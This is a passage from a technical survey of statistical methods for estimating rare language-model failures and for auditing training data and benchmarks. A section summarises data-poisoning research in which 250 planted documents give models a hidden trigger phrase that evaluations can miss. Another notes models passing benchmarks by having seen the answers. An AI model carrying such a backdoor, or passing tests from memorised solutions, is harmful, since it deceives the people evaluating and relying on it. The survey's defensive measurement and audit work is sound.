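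The *cross-entropy method* turns a pilot into a guess. From a family of possible altered versions, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_i y_i\,w_i\,\log q(x_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of pilot output $i$. This is the version most likely to have written the pilot's failures, with each failure counted according to how common it is in the original. If the pilot contains no failures, the sum is zero for every version, and the tester has no basis for choosing. As Yang and colleagues point out, finding examples of a rare failure can itself be a rare-event problem.

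Wu and Hilton worked on an earlier, simpler version of the task. They estimated how often random inputs would make a particular token the model's most likely next one, and searched for inputs that made this more common, according to Yang and colleagues. Most of the methods from 2026 keep the input fixed and estimate how often the model's random sampling produces a failure.

### Changing the model

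Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They use the cross-entropy method and a pilot on 10% of the prompts to choose how strong the change is, how heavily to mix in the original model's token probabilities, and after how many tokens the original model takes over. They then draw 1,000 outputs per prompt, have an automatic judge label them, and reweight the results.

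They tested this on five small open models with 313 harmful requests, and compared each estimate with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 ordinary outputs. Most estimates agreed well. The comparison left out every prompt for which the 10,000 outputs contained no harmful answer, so it couldn't test the rarest failures. It was also imprecise for the rare failures it included. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 outputs contain about 10 failures, and a count of 10 gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.05% to 0.18%.

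An estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated rate of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording. So a company that wants a rate for all its traffic has to sample prompts as well as answers.

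ALE, the method that Reichherzer and colleagues used on the code for comparing secret tokens, changes a model by reversing its fine-tuning. It compares the token probabilities before and after the fine-tuning, then moves them in the opposite direction until failures are common. One step is the distance between the two models, so the base model is at 0 and the fine-tuned model is at −1. The logarithm of the failure rate often changes in a nearly straight line along this path. ALE measures the failure rate $P$ at an amplified point $\alpha$ and extends the line back to the model of interest at $\beta$:

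$$\log \hat P(\beta) = \log \hat P(\alpha) + (\beta-\alpha)\,\hat s .$$

ALE estimates the slope $\hat s$ from the same outputs. For each failure, the two models' token probabilities give the rate at which that output becomes more likely as $\alpha$ increases, and averaging this rate over all the failures estimates the slope of the log failure rate. ALE also chooses $\alpha$ without labels, by measuring how far the outputs have moved from the base model's at a range of settings, so people or programs only have to label one batch.

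In the secret-token test, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at $\alpha = 4.5$. If the failure rate fell by a factor of 6 each time $\alpha$ decreased by 1, the base model's rate, at $\alpha = 0$, would be about 0.004%. If the true factor were 7, the rate would be half that, so a small error in the factor has a large effect over several steps.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked ALE against direct counts on 41 targets, and 37 estimates were within a factor of three. The typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.4. In a related test, a sample of 1,024 ordinary outputs per target would have contained no failures for 30 of 49 targets. But all the targets involved short pieces of code from versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, and each of the 41 had at least five failures in its direct count. ALE would be most useful for failures too rare to count directly, but nobody could check its estimates for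 those failures.

Yang and colleagues instead train an altered version of the model using a substitute signal, so they need no examples of the failure. They tested this on events with known probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$ in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates from 128 outputs were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Some of these events were the appearance of particular tokens, which a program can check exactly. A training signal for dangerous medical advice would be much harder to create.

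### Changing the inputs

Kim and colleagues left the model alone and changed which maths problems it received. They used the cross-entropy method to find the names and numbers that appeared in failures:

1. Give every name and number in a template the same probability.
2. Draw between 500 and 100,000 problems and check the model's answers.
3. Increase the probability of values that appear in the failures, weighting each failure back to its original frequency. Move only a tenth of the way to the new probabilities.
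4. Repeat this for ten rounds, then mix in 10%, 30% or 50% of ordinary problems and estimate the failure rate.

If a round contains no failures, the probabilities don't change. With a failure rate of 0.1%, a round of 500 problems would contain no failures 61% of the time. For nine pairings of a model and a template, Kim and colleagues found no failures in about 100,000 problems, so a search would have had no failures to update the probabilities with.

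The savings depended on how concentrated the failures were. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to get an equally narrow interval, including the search runs. For gpt-oss-20b-low, the largest saving was about sevenfold, and where failures were common the method saved little or nothing. These figures use the best search size for each template. Kim and colleagues also counted only settings whose intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. A tester who didn't know the true rate couldn't check this.

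### Continuing the promising outputs

*Weighted ensemble sampling* starts many outputs at once, pauses them at intervals, and copies the ones that seem to be heading for a failure. The model and the input stay the same. Suppose a tester starts 100 stories, each with a weight of 0.01, and after a few sentences 2 of them look likely to turn toxic. She continues 50 copies drawn from those 2 and 50 drawn from the other 98. The first 50 share a total weight of 0.02, so each gets 0.0004. The other 50 share 0.98, so each gets 0.0196. If 10 of the first group turn toxic and none of the second do, the estimated rate is $10 \times 0.0004$, or 0.4%.

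The estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the stories, but bad grouping makes it very imprecise. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested the method on a very small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 attempts. Each run used 14,336 samples. Grouping by the model's internal representations early on and by a toxicity score later worked best, and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was less efficient than ordinary sampling. With random groups, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero.

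Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this test. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 per 100,000, while the binomial formula gives about 2.9 for ordinary sampling. This conflicts with the 10- to 20-fold savings that Angell and colleagues reported. The comparison doesn't settle which method is better, because Liu and colleagues developed a competing method and the toxic stories were rarer than most of the failures in Angell and colleagues' tests. The reference rate was also uncertain, since it came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million.

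| Method | What it changes | What needs labels | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The model's activations | A pilot on 10% of prompts, then the final outputs | Model weights |
| ALE | Token probabilities, by reversing fine-tuning | One batch of outputs | Token probabilities from both models |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's weights, by training | The final outputs | Model weights |
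| Cross-entropy search over inputs | Which inputs the model receives | Every round of the search | Ability to run the model on chosen inputs |
| Weighted ensemble | Which unfinished outputs continue | The final outputs | Control of generation, and internal representations for the best grouping |

A company that uses another developer's model through an ordinary interface could probably use only the search over inputs.

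### Failures that altered sampling leaves out

The main objection to altered sampling is that it measures only the failures it reproduces. If the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model does produce, most samples will contain no examples of it, and the estimate will be too low without looking uncertain.

In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks, 21 of 175,104 ordinary outputs failed, a rate of 0.012%. Reweighting the amplified outputs gave an estimate 77 times too low, and the upper end of its 95% interval was 2% of the directly counted rate. None of the failing programs from the ordinary outputs had appeared among the amplified failures. Using a labelled pilot to choose the altered model still gave an estimate about 60 times too low.

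Another task shows how this can happen. Reichherzer and colleagues had fine-tuned the model to load files safely. In the two versions with the most fine-tuning, every failure in the direct counts came from code that loaded the file safely but didn't handle the error that a malicious file caused. Reversing the fine-tuning probably brought back mainly the unsafe loading it had suppressed. The reweighted estimate was 24 times too low for one of these versions and 11 times too high for the other, where a rare failure happened to appear in the sample.

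Making failures even more common can worsen the problem. In a separate experiment, a single output accounted for 99.1% of one estimate. When the researchers made failures more common still, that output didn't appear in the new sample, and the estimate was 283 times too low.

ALE's straight line is less vulnerable because it uses the amplified failures only to measure a rate and a slope. In the task where reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low, the line's estimate was 31% too high. The line can still be wrong because the true path may bend. It overestimated one rate fivefold, and on another task it would have been 11 times too high for one model and 71 times too high for the other. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the amplified outputs fail, which excludes that task, but the researchers added this rule after seeing the direct counts.

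The usual safeguard is to mix in ordinary samples. If a share $\lambda$ of the sample comes from the original distribution, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$, so the maximum weight in Kim and colleagues' mixtures ranges from 2 to 10. Mixing also gives every failure some chance of appearing, but that chance may be tiny. Suppose the altered assistant never confuses the two drugs, and the tester mixes in 10% of ordinary answers. A sample of 1,000 has a 2% chance of containing a confusion. If it does, that one answer has a weight of 10 and adds one percentage point to the estimate, ten times the true failure rate. The other 98% of samples still give an estimate of about 0.08%.

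Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token, which limits each token's ratio but not the product over a long answer. Switching to the original model after the opening tokens keeps the weights more even, because all the later ratios are exactly 1. But it can't amplify a failure that depends on something the model writes much later.

Comparing two estimates from the same outputs can also reveal a problem. In the first coding task, ALE's line and the reweighted estimate differed by a factor of 100, which suggests that something was wrong. The comparison is less useful when both methods miss the same failures. In the file-loading task, both underestimated one model's failure rate, the line by a factor of 8 and reweighting by a factor of 24.

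### When people have to label the outputs

These studies use programs or other models to label their outputs, and most need far more labels than people could provide. Angell and colleagues' test used 313,000 altered outputs per model, which one person would need about two and a half working years to label at a minute each. Even the smallest of Kim and colleagues' searches needed 5,000 checked answers.

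ALE is the most practical of these methods for human review, because choosing where to measure requires no labels. With 256 labels, 39 of 49 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts; with 64 labels, 35 of 49 were. The company could therefore study several prompts with its budget of 2,000 reviews, if it had the token probabilities. In a weighted ensemble, a program could group the unfinished outputs and people could label only the finished ones, but the story test used 14,336 finished outputs per run.

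Importance sampling does not reduce the bias from false flags. In the balanced version, half of the sampled answers are sound, and each has a weight of about 2, compared with 0.002 for a true error. If a reviewer wrongly flags one sound answer in a sample of 100, she adds about 2 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.1%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about 40% of samples would contain at least one such mistake. A second reviewer rechecking flags should therefore start with the outputs that have the largest weights.

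An automatic judge's false flags also accumulate when each prompt is run many times. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each prompt and found at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B for 74% of the prompts. A judge with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would have flagged at least one answer for about 63% of the prompts even if the model had never answered harmfully. The same judge also labelled the reweighted outputs, so the agreement between the two sets of estimates is no evidence that its labels were right.

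People also tend to revise their definition of a failure as they read outputs. They can relabel the saved outputs, but a model altered to fit the old definition may have produced few of the outputs that now count. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the failure rate from about 4 to 29 per 100,000. When they reused the saved outputs, the two methods that sampled from altered models gave estimates about 60% too low. The weighted ensemble's estimates were off by 1–14%, because it had sampled from the original model throughout.

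A company with 2,000 reviews for one prompt could use 500 on outputs from the altered model and 1,500 on ordinary outputs. If the first group gave an estimate of 0.004% and the second contained no failures, the company could report that the failures it knows how to reproduce occur in about 0.004% of ordinary outputs. It could claim only that the total failure rate, including any failures the altered model never produces, is below 0.2%.

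## Reviewing training data and other fixed datasets

A finished training set contains a fixed number of bad documents, so reviewers can only choose where to look for them. They can't make failures more common, as a tester can by altering a model. The advantages of fixed data are that a program can search every document and that a bad document stays gone once somebody deletes it.

### Small numbers in a large dataset

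Suppose a dataset contains $K$ bad documents and reviewers read a random share $a$ of the whole set. Each bad document escapes them with probability $1-a$, so the chance that all of them escape is about

$$\Pr(\text{no bad documents in the sample}) \approx (1-a)^K .$$

The table gives the share that reviewers have to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad document.

| Bad documents in the dataset | Share to read | Documents to read out of one billion |
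|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 950 million |
| 10 | 26% | 259 million |
| 250 | 1.2% | 11.9 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |

A few hundred documents can be enough to change what a model does. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make the models write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

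A random sample of 10,000 documents from a corpus of one billion has about a 0.25% chance of containing any of 250 planted documents. If reviewers find no bad documents in the sample, the upper bound on the rate of bad documents is 0.03%. The corpus could therefore still contain up to 300,000 of them, 1,200 times as many as the attack needed. If the corpus were 20 times larger, reviewers would have to read 20 times as many documents to have the same chance of finding any of the 250.

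Testing the finished model may not reveal the problem either, because the attack is designed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged unless the phrase appears. Souly and colleagues note that typical evaluations can miss it.

It is uncertain how widely the constant number holds. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and in a related experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to bad documents depends on its size and how far its training has progressed. However, one of its tests measured how well models predicted clean text, rather than a hidden response to a phrase.

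*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied slanted comments planted in public discussions. When these made up 0.001% of the training text, a very small model chose the favoured answer 58.3% of the time instead of 55.3%. Later training to follow instructions left about 40% of the effect of such comments in the smallest model and less than 15% in the largest ones. The number of documents that matters therefore probably depends on the kind of harm, and a company can't assume that fewer than 250 bad documents are safe.

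### Duplicates and shared sources

Developers assemble training sets from websites, older datasets and contractors' work, so a fault in one source can produce thousands of items with the same problem. These items provide less information about the failure rate than independent items would, because of the design effect, but the clustering makes bad items easier to find and remove.

Suppose one bad page appears 250 times in a dataset. A random sample is as likely to include a copy as it would be to include one of 250 different bad pages, but once a reviewer finds one copy, a program can delete them all. If the developer removes duplicates before the review, only one copy remains. A random sample will almost certainly miss it, but the model will also train on just that copy. Reviewers should therefore sample the version of the dataset that the model will train on.

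Where the data comes from matters even more than whether it contains copies. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) examined five large collections of web text in many languages. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix pair sentences with translations, while OSCAR and mC4 contain ordinary text. The researchers drew about 100 random lines from each of the 205 corpora they chose, where a corpus is one language's part of one collection. For each of the roughly 21,000 lines, 51 volunteers, sharing the work, marked whether it was in the right language and, where relevant, correctly translated.

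| Collection | Correct lines, each language counted equally | Correct lines, languages weighted by size | Corpora less than half correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% | 44 of 65 |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% | 4 of 21 |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% | 19 of 20 |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% | 11 of 51 |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% | 9 of 48 |

The gap between the first two columns explains why such bad corpora went unnoticed. More than 63% of a random sample from mC4 would come from its eight largest languages, nearly all of which are in very good condition. A simple random sample of OSCAR would suggest that 99% of the collection is fine. That is roughly true of its sentences overall, but in 11 of its languages most lines are unusable.

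The averages are rough because Kreutzer and colleagues included the smallest languages instead of choosing languages at random. In 15 corpora, the volunteers found no correct lines. The researchers describe these corpora as having no usable text, but even when all 100 sampled lines are bad, up to 3% of the corpus could still be good. That hardly matters when deciding whether to discard the corpus. A sample of 100 lines per source is very effective when most of the source is bad, and a native speaker could read 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes.

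A more recent audit, of the multilingual web dataset *HPLT 3.0* (2025), used the same design with larger samples. Native or fluent speakers read between 50 and 1,000 random documents in each of 23 languages. Few documents overall were in the wrong language, but the Bosnian part was mostly Serbian and the Asturian part often contained Spanish. Of two people who read Czech documents, one found unnatural text in 34% of them and the other in 1%. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, so reading more documents wouldn't have settled the rate without a clearer rule for what counts as unnatural.

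### Searching for known material

When bad items are extremely rare, a search for known examples can find what random reading would miss. LAION-5B is a dataset of more than five billion links to captioned images, parts of which developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset for child sexual abuse images by comparing hashes (digital fingerprints) with those of known images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the material, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where possible.

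The first matches guided the rest of the search, much as a pilot guides a main review. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 matches in one segment of the dataset led to 2,773 similar images, of which 1,954 were still online. The search produced 88 further matches, about 4.5% of the images still online. That rate is roughly 100,000 times the share of known material in the whole dataset.

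LAION, which compiled the dataset, later repeated the check with longer lists. It compared every link with 16.2 million hashes and removed 2,236 links, or 0.000038% of the total (LAION, 2024). A random sample would have needed nearly 8 million links for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and argues that claims of many thousands are therefore wrong. But the bound covers only images that child-protection organisations already knew about. According to IT World Canada, the Stanford team considered its own count a serious underestimate, partly because the lists of known images were incomplete and some links no longer worked.

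The overlap between the lists also suggests that they missed some images. The organisations' lists matched 1,147 links and Thiel's matched 1,714. Together they matched 2,236 different links, so about 625 were on both. Applying the two-reviewer formula from software inspection gives a total of about 3,100. This estimate is rough because Thiel had used some of the same Canadian data, which makes it too low, while any false matches would make it too high.

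A random check of the unmatched images could not have settled the question, because it would have had to cover millions of images and most people cannot legally view the material they would be looking for.

The contents of a dataset made of links can also change. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that its curators published as a table of web addresses. Anyone who wants the images has to download them, and by then some pages may have changed or disappeared. Two developers can therefore train on different images from the same dataset, and an auditor may examine a third version. If developers save a hash of every file when they train, an auditor can check whether her files match theirs.

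### Labels that an algorithm flags

Many datasets pair items with labels, such as photographs with the names of the objects they show, and the labels can be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used datasets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged labels to which a trained model assigned a low probability, and five crowd workers judged each flagged item selected for review. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags they reviewed, which put the average error rate at 3.3% or more.

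The algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 test images in ImageNet, an image collection, and workers confirmed label errors in 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of the test set. Northcutt and colleagues then had experts examine one random unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes, and the experts judged 16% of those labels wrong. Unflagged images made up 89% of the test set, so their errors amounted to about 14% of all test images. This raised the estimated total from 6% to about 20%, which means the algorithm had led workers to fewer than a third of the estimated errors.

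The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, so one reviewer could have read the random sample in about 19 hours. That sample changed the estimate far more than checking more flagged images could have. But the 20% estimate depends on what counts as an error. For more than half of the unflagged images with wrong labels, both the given label and an alternative fitted the picture. Accepting either label would reduce the error rate among unflagged images from 16% to about 7%.

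The share of bad items in a suspicious group also varies too much to guess. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined two sets of images that earlier models had got wrong. Human reviewers found 41% of the labels wrong in a sample from ImageNet-Hard, while automatic judges found only 4% wrong in a sample from ImageNet-A. Applying the rate from one set to the other would have given an estimate that was off by a factor of ten.

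### What targeted review establishes

If reviewers read only suspicious items, the number of failures they confirm is a minimum for the whole dataset. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems graded by automatic tests. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required particular implementation details and rejected other correct solutions.

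If the engineers were right about those 82 problems, at least 16.4% of the 500-problem benchmark is flawed. The audit gives no estimate for the 362 problems it didn't cover. The evidence doesn't support applying the 59.4% rate to the whole benchmark, which would give 297 flawed problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 audited problems for being troublesome.

The other 362 problems are probably better, since a test that rejects correct solutions will usually make a model fail. But a test that accepts wrong solutions makes a problem easier, so o3 might have passed it every time. A model can also pass an unfair test by remembering the original solution from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and found signs that the model had seen some of the answers.

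A small random sample would have removed most of the uncertainty about the total. If the engineers had read a random 60 of the other 362 problems and found no flaws, they could have said with 95% confidence that at most 16 of the 362 were flawed. The total would then be between 82 and 98 problems, or 16% to 20% of the benchmark.

*Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, selected more broadly in its audit of Arabic benchmarks, reviewing every item that at least one of the strongest models answered incorrectly. It treated a wrong answer as a reason for review, not as proof of a defect. Using several models makes it less likely that a bad item goes unreviewed because one model guessed or memorized the official answer, but the method still misses any item with a wrong official answer that every model gives.

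*SALUS* (2026) reports a review of 200 tasks drawn at random from the 1,534 in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. The researchers found 68 of the 200 faulty. Because the sample was random, this gives an estimate of 34% for the whole set, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 40%, or roughly 430 to 615 tasks. BIRD's own team had reviewed the benchmark and released corrections in November 2025, but these changed only 21 of the 68 faulty tasks, so that review caught at most about 31% of them.

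Random sampling requires relatively few reviews when errors are common. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested its auditing method on 30,908 ImageNet records, of which 8.09% had wrong labels. Two versions of the method needed medians of 1,394 and 1,539 reviews to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. The ordinary formula would give the same margin with about 730 reviews, but the auditor would have to fix that number in advance. The paper's method needs more reviews because it lets the auditor stop at any point, as does the betting method for financial audits.

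Auditors can also check a sample of their own decisions. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a blind recheck of 90 labels from an audit of 1,400 computer-security tasks, with extra checks on tasks that the audit had marked as inconsistent. The recheck overturned two labels, both among the 25 sampled from a group of 149 tasks. The raw error rate is 2.2%, but weighting by group size lowers it to 0.85%. The researchers decline to treat 0.85% as an upper bound, because groups with no observed errors may still contain some. For example, they found no errors in 40 tasks that the audit had passed, but the error rate in that group could still be as high as 7%.

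### A procedure for a training set

Suppose a company has collected one billion documents from 20 sources and can pay for 2,000 reviews. It could combine these designs as follows:

1. *Save the exact version.* Record a hash, the source and the number of copies for every document.
2. *Divide the documents by source.* Give separate strata to languages or contractors that might have problems of their own.
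3. *Read a random pilot from every source.* With 30 documents from each, the pilot takes 600 reviews. If a tenth of a source's documents are bad, the pilot has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.
4. *Search the whole dataset.* Programs look for known bad files, copies of the pilot's finds and documents that resemble them. People then read a random 600 of the hits to see how many are correct.
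5. *Check the remainder at random.* The last 800 reviews go to a random sample of the documents that no search flagged.

Suppose the searches flag 2 million documents, and people review 600 of them and find that 450 are bad. The company can estimate that the searches found about 1.5 million bad documents, give or take 70,000. If 800 reviews of the remainder find none, up to 0.37% of it, or about 3.7 million documents, could still be bad. That is more than twice as many as the searches found. The 800 reviews rule out a widespread problem, but they can't rule out a few hundred planted documents.

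The company could delete all 2 million hits without reading every one. It would lose about 500,000 sound documents, only 0.05% of the set. LAION made a similar choice for one release, removing about 65 million links that both a classifier and a keyword filter had flagged as suspicious.

Filtering out bad lines can remove too much of a small source. Kreutzer and colleagues ran an automatic language filter on their worst translation corpora. The typical share of correct lines rose from 14% to 44%, but the filter also removed more than three quarters of the correct lines. For Oromo and Lingala, two African languages, it left only a few thousand sentences in the right language, probably too few to be useful.

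A new version of a dataset can bring back an old problem, because the next crawl may collect the same pages again. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of Slovak web text, addresses this with repeatable audits. People who know the language write down what should be true of the data, and a program checks it every time someone rebuilds the corpus. These checks catch known problems that return, but finding new problems still requires a random sample from each new version.

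Planted documents are easiest to find when they all come from one small source. If 250 of a website's 10,000 documents are planted (2.5%), reading 30 at random gives a 53% chance of finding at least one, and reading 120 gives a 95% chance. But a billion-document crawl could contain 100,000 websites of that size, and reading 30 documents from each would take 3 million reviews. The company would have to reserve the larger samples for sources where an attacker could most easily add text, such as sites that anyone can edit.

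## When a few failures carry most of the harm

A failure rate doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. If a few failures do most of the harm, a company can know its failure rate accurately and still know little about its losses.

A small pilot can miss the few failures that cause most of the harm for several reasons. Harm per failure may have a heavy tail. A handful of prompts may produce failures often while the rest almost never do, or failures may come in many kinds, each so rare that the pilot includes only some of them. These problems need different calculations, and a pilot large enough for one can be far too small for another.

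### Heavy-tailed harm

Suppose the company works out what each failure costs to put right. The cheapest failures cost $100, and the costs follow a *Pareto distribution*, in which the share of failures that cost more than $x$ dollars is

$$\Pr(X > x) = \left(\frac{100}{x}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The *tail index* $\alpha$ determines how quickly large costs become rare, and a lower index means a heavier tail. In an invented example with an index of 1.2, half the failures cost less than $178, but the mean is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)\times 100$, or $600. The most expensive 1% cost at least $4,640 each and $27,850 on average.

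The worst share $q$ of failures carries a share $q^{1-1/\alpha}$ of the total harm. With $\alpha = 1.2$, the worst 1% of failures carry $0.01^{1/6}$, or about 46%, of the harm. This percentage depends heavily on $\alpha$.

| Tail index | Share of total cost in the worst 1% of failures |
|---:|---:|
| 1.1 | 66% |
| 1.2 | 46% |
| 1.5 | 22% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 5% |

Reviewers have to read about 300 long agent tasks to find 20 failures. The chance that none of the 20 is among the worst 1% of failures is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. In pilots that miss the worst 1%, the average cost per failure is about $325, little more than half the true mean.

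The other 18% of pilots tend to overestimate, because one failure costing $27,850 adds about $1,400 to the mean of 20. These high estimates balance the low ones, so the sample mean is right on average over many pilots. But about five pilots in six give a figure below $600, and a typical one gives about $340.

The calculated standard error is also too small. A Pareto distribution with a tail index below 2 has infinite variance, but the variance of any 20 observed costs is finite. In pilots that miss the worst 1%, the calculated standard error is about $100, so an interval of two standard errors around $325 ends near $530 and excludes the true mean. Real costs have a ceiling, but if it is far above anything in the pilot, the sample behaves almost as if there were none. The pilot is also a poor guide to Neyman quotas based on cost, because high kurtosis makes estimates of spread unreliable,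 as Cai and Rafi showed.

The estimate improves very slowly as reviewers find more failures. Normally, quadrupling the number of observations halves the error of the sample mean. Here the error shrinks only with the sixth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 64 times as many failures. Even with 100,000 failures, the typical estimate would be about 10% too low.

For the same reason, small pilots underestimate how concentrated costs are. In a typical pilot of 20, the costliest failure accounts for about 25% of the cost found, while the worst 5% of all failures account for 61% of the true total. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) derives this bias for Pareto distributions and finds that it weakens as the tail index approaches 2. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the bias remains significant even in very large samples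 when the tail is very heavy. Evenly spread costs in a small pilot are therefore little evidence that a company's costs are evenly spread overall.

The company could instead estimate the tail index and calculate the mean cost from it. But if 20 failures give an estimate of 1.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 1.78. At 1.78, the worst 1% of failures account for 13% of the total cost. Below 1, the distribution has no finite mean. The interval also assumes that costs follow a Pareto distribution everywhere, including far beyond the largest cost in the pilot.

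### Averages that resist extreme values

Statisticians often use averages that a single extreme value cannot distort. One is the *trimmed mean*, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values. If the company drops the top and bottom 5%, its estimate becomes more stable, but it settles at about $256 however many failures the company finds. That estimate leaves out the top 5% of failures, which account for 61% of the cost.

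A *median of means* divides the failures into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. With 20 failures in five groups of four, the result is typically about $260, because most groups of four contain no very costly failure. Larger groups would bring the estimate closer to $600, but as slowly as the ordinary mean approaches it.

These methods suit data whose extreme values are recording errors, such as misplaced decimal points. The extreme values in the company's log are real losses, so multiplying a robust average by the number of failures gives a total that is far too low, even though that average can describe an ordinary failure well.

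### Prompts with very different failure probabilities

Variation between prompts matters most when people repeat a prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the success probabilities of adversarial prompts with a Beta distribution. If every attempt uses a newly drawn prompt, each attempt's overall chance of success is the mean of that distribution.

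Suppose failure rates across prompts follow a $\text{Beta}(0.1, 9.9)$ distribution, which has a mean of 1%. Most prompts almost never produce a failure, and a few do so often. Trying 100 randomly chosen prompts once each has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, while trying a single randomly chosen prompt 100 times has a 22% chance. But a user who finds one of the failure-prone prompts can get failures repeatedly and share the prompt with others.

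Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be among far more prompts than anyone has tested. They rely on a branch of statistics called *extreme value theory*, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a random set of prompts and estimate, for each, the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They call this the *elicitation probability*.
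2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert that score back to a probability.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. A line through these two points gives the remaining rows of the table.

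| One prompt in | Has a failure probability above | Basis |
|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Written as powers of ten, the measured probabilities are $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by three quarters, so the next three values are $10^{-2.25}$, $10^{-1.69}$ and $10^{-1.27}$. The last is the forecast for a million prompts, and it means the worst prompt would fail about once in 20 tries, compared with about once in 1,000 for the worst prompt in the test.

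The same line also gives forecasts of the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold and of the chance of at least one failure when every prompt gets a single answer. That chance can be high even if no individual prompt is very likely to cause one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous chemical and biological information on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They fitted lines to results from 100 to 1,000 prompts, then forecast the probability of failure on the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000.

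The line's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of its forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. This is an advantage for the line, because an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake before a release.

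These tests mostly measured the probability that a model would write one particular sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. But a model could word the same dangerous information in many other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with 10,000 prompts, drawing 100 or 500 answers to each and checking for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50%.

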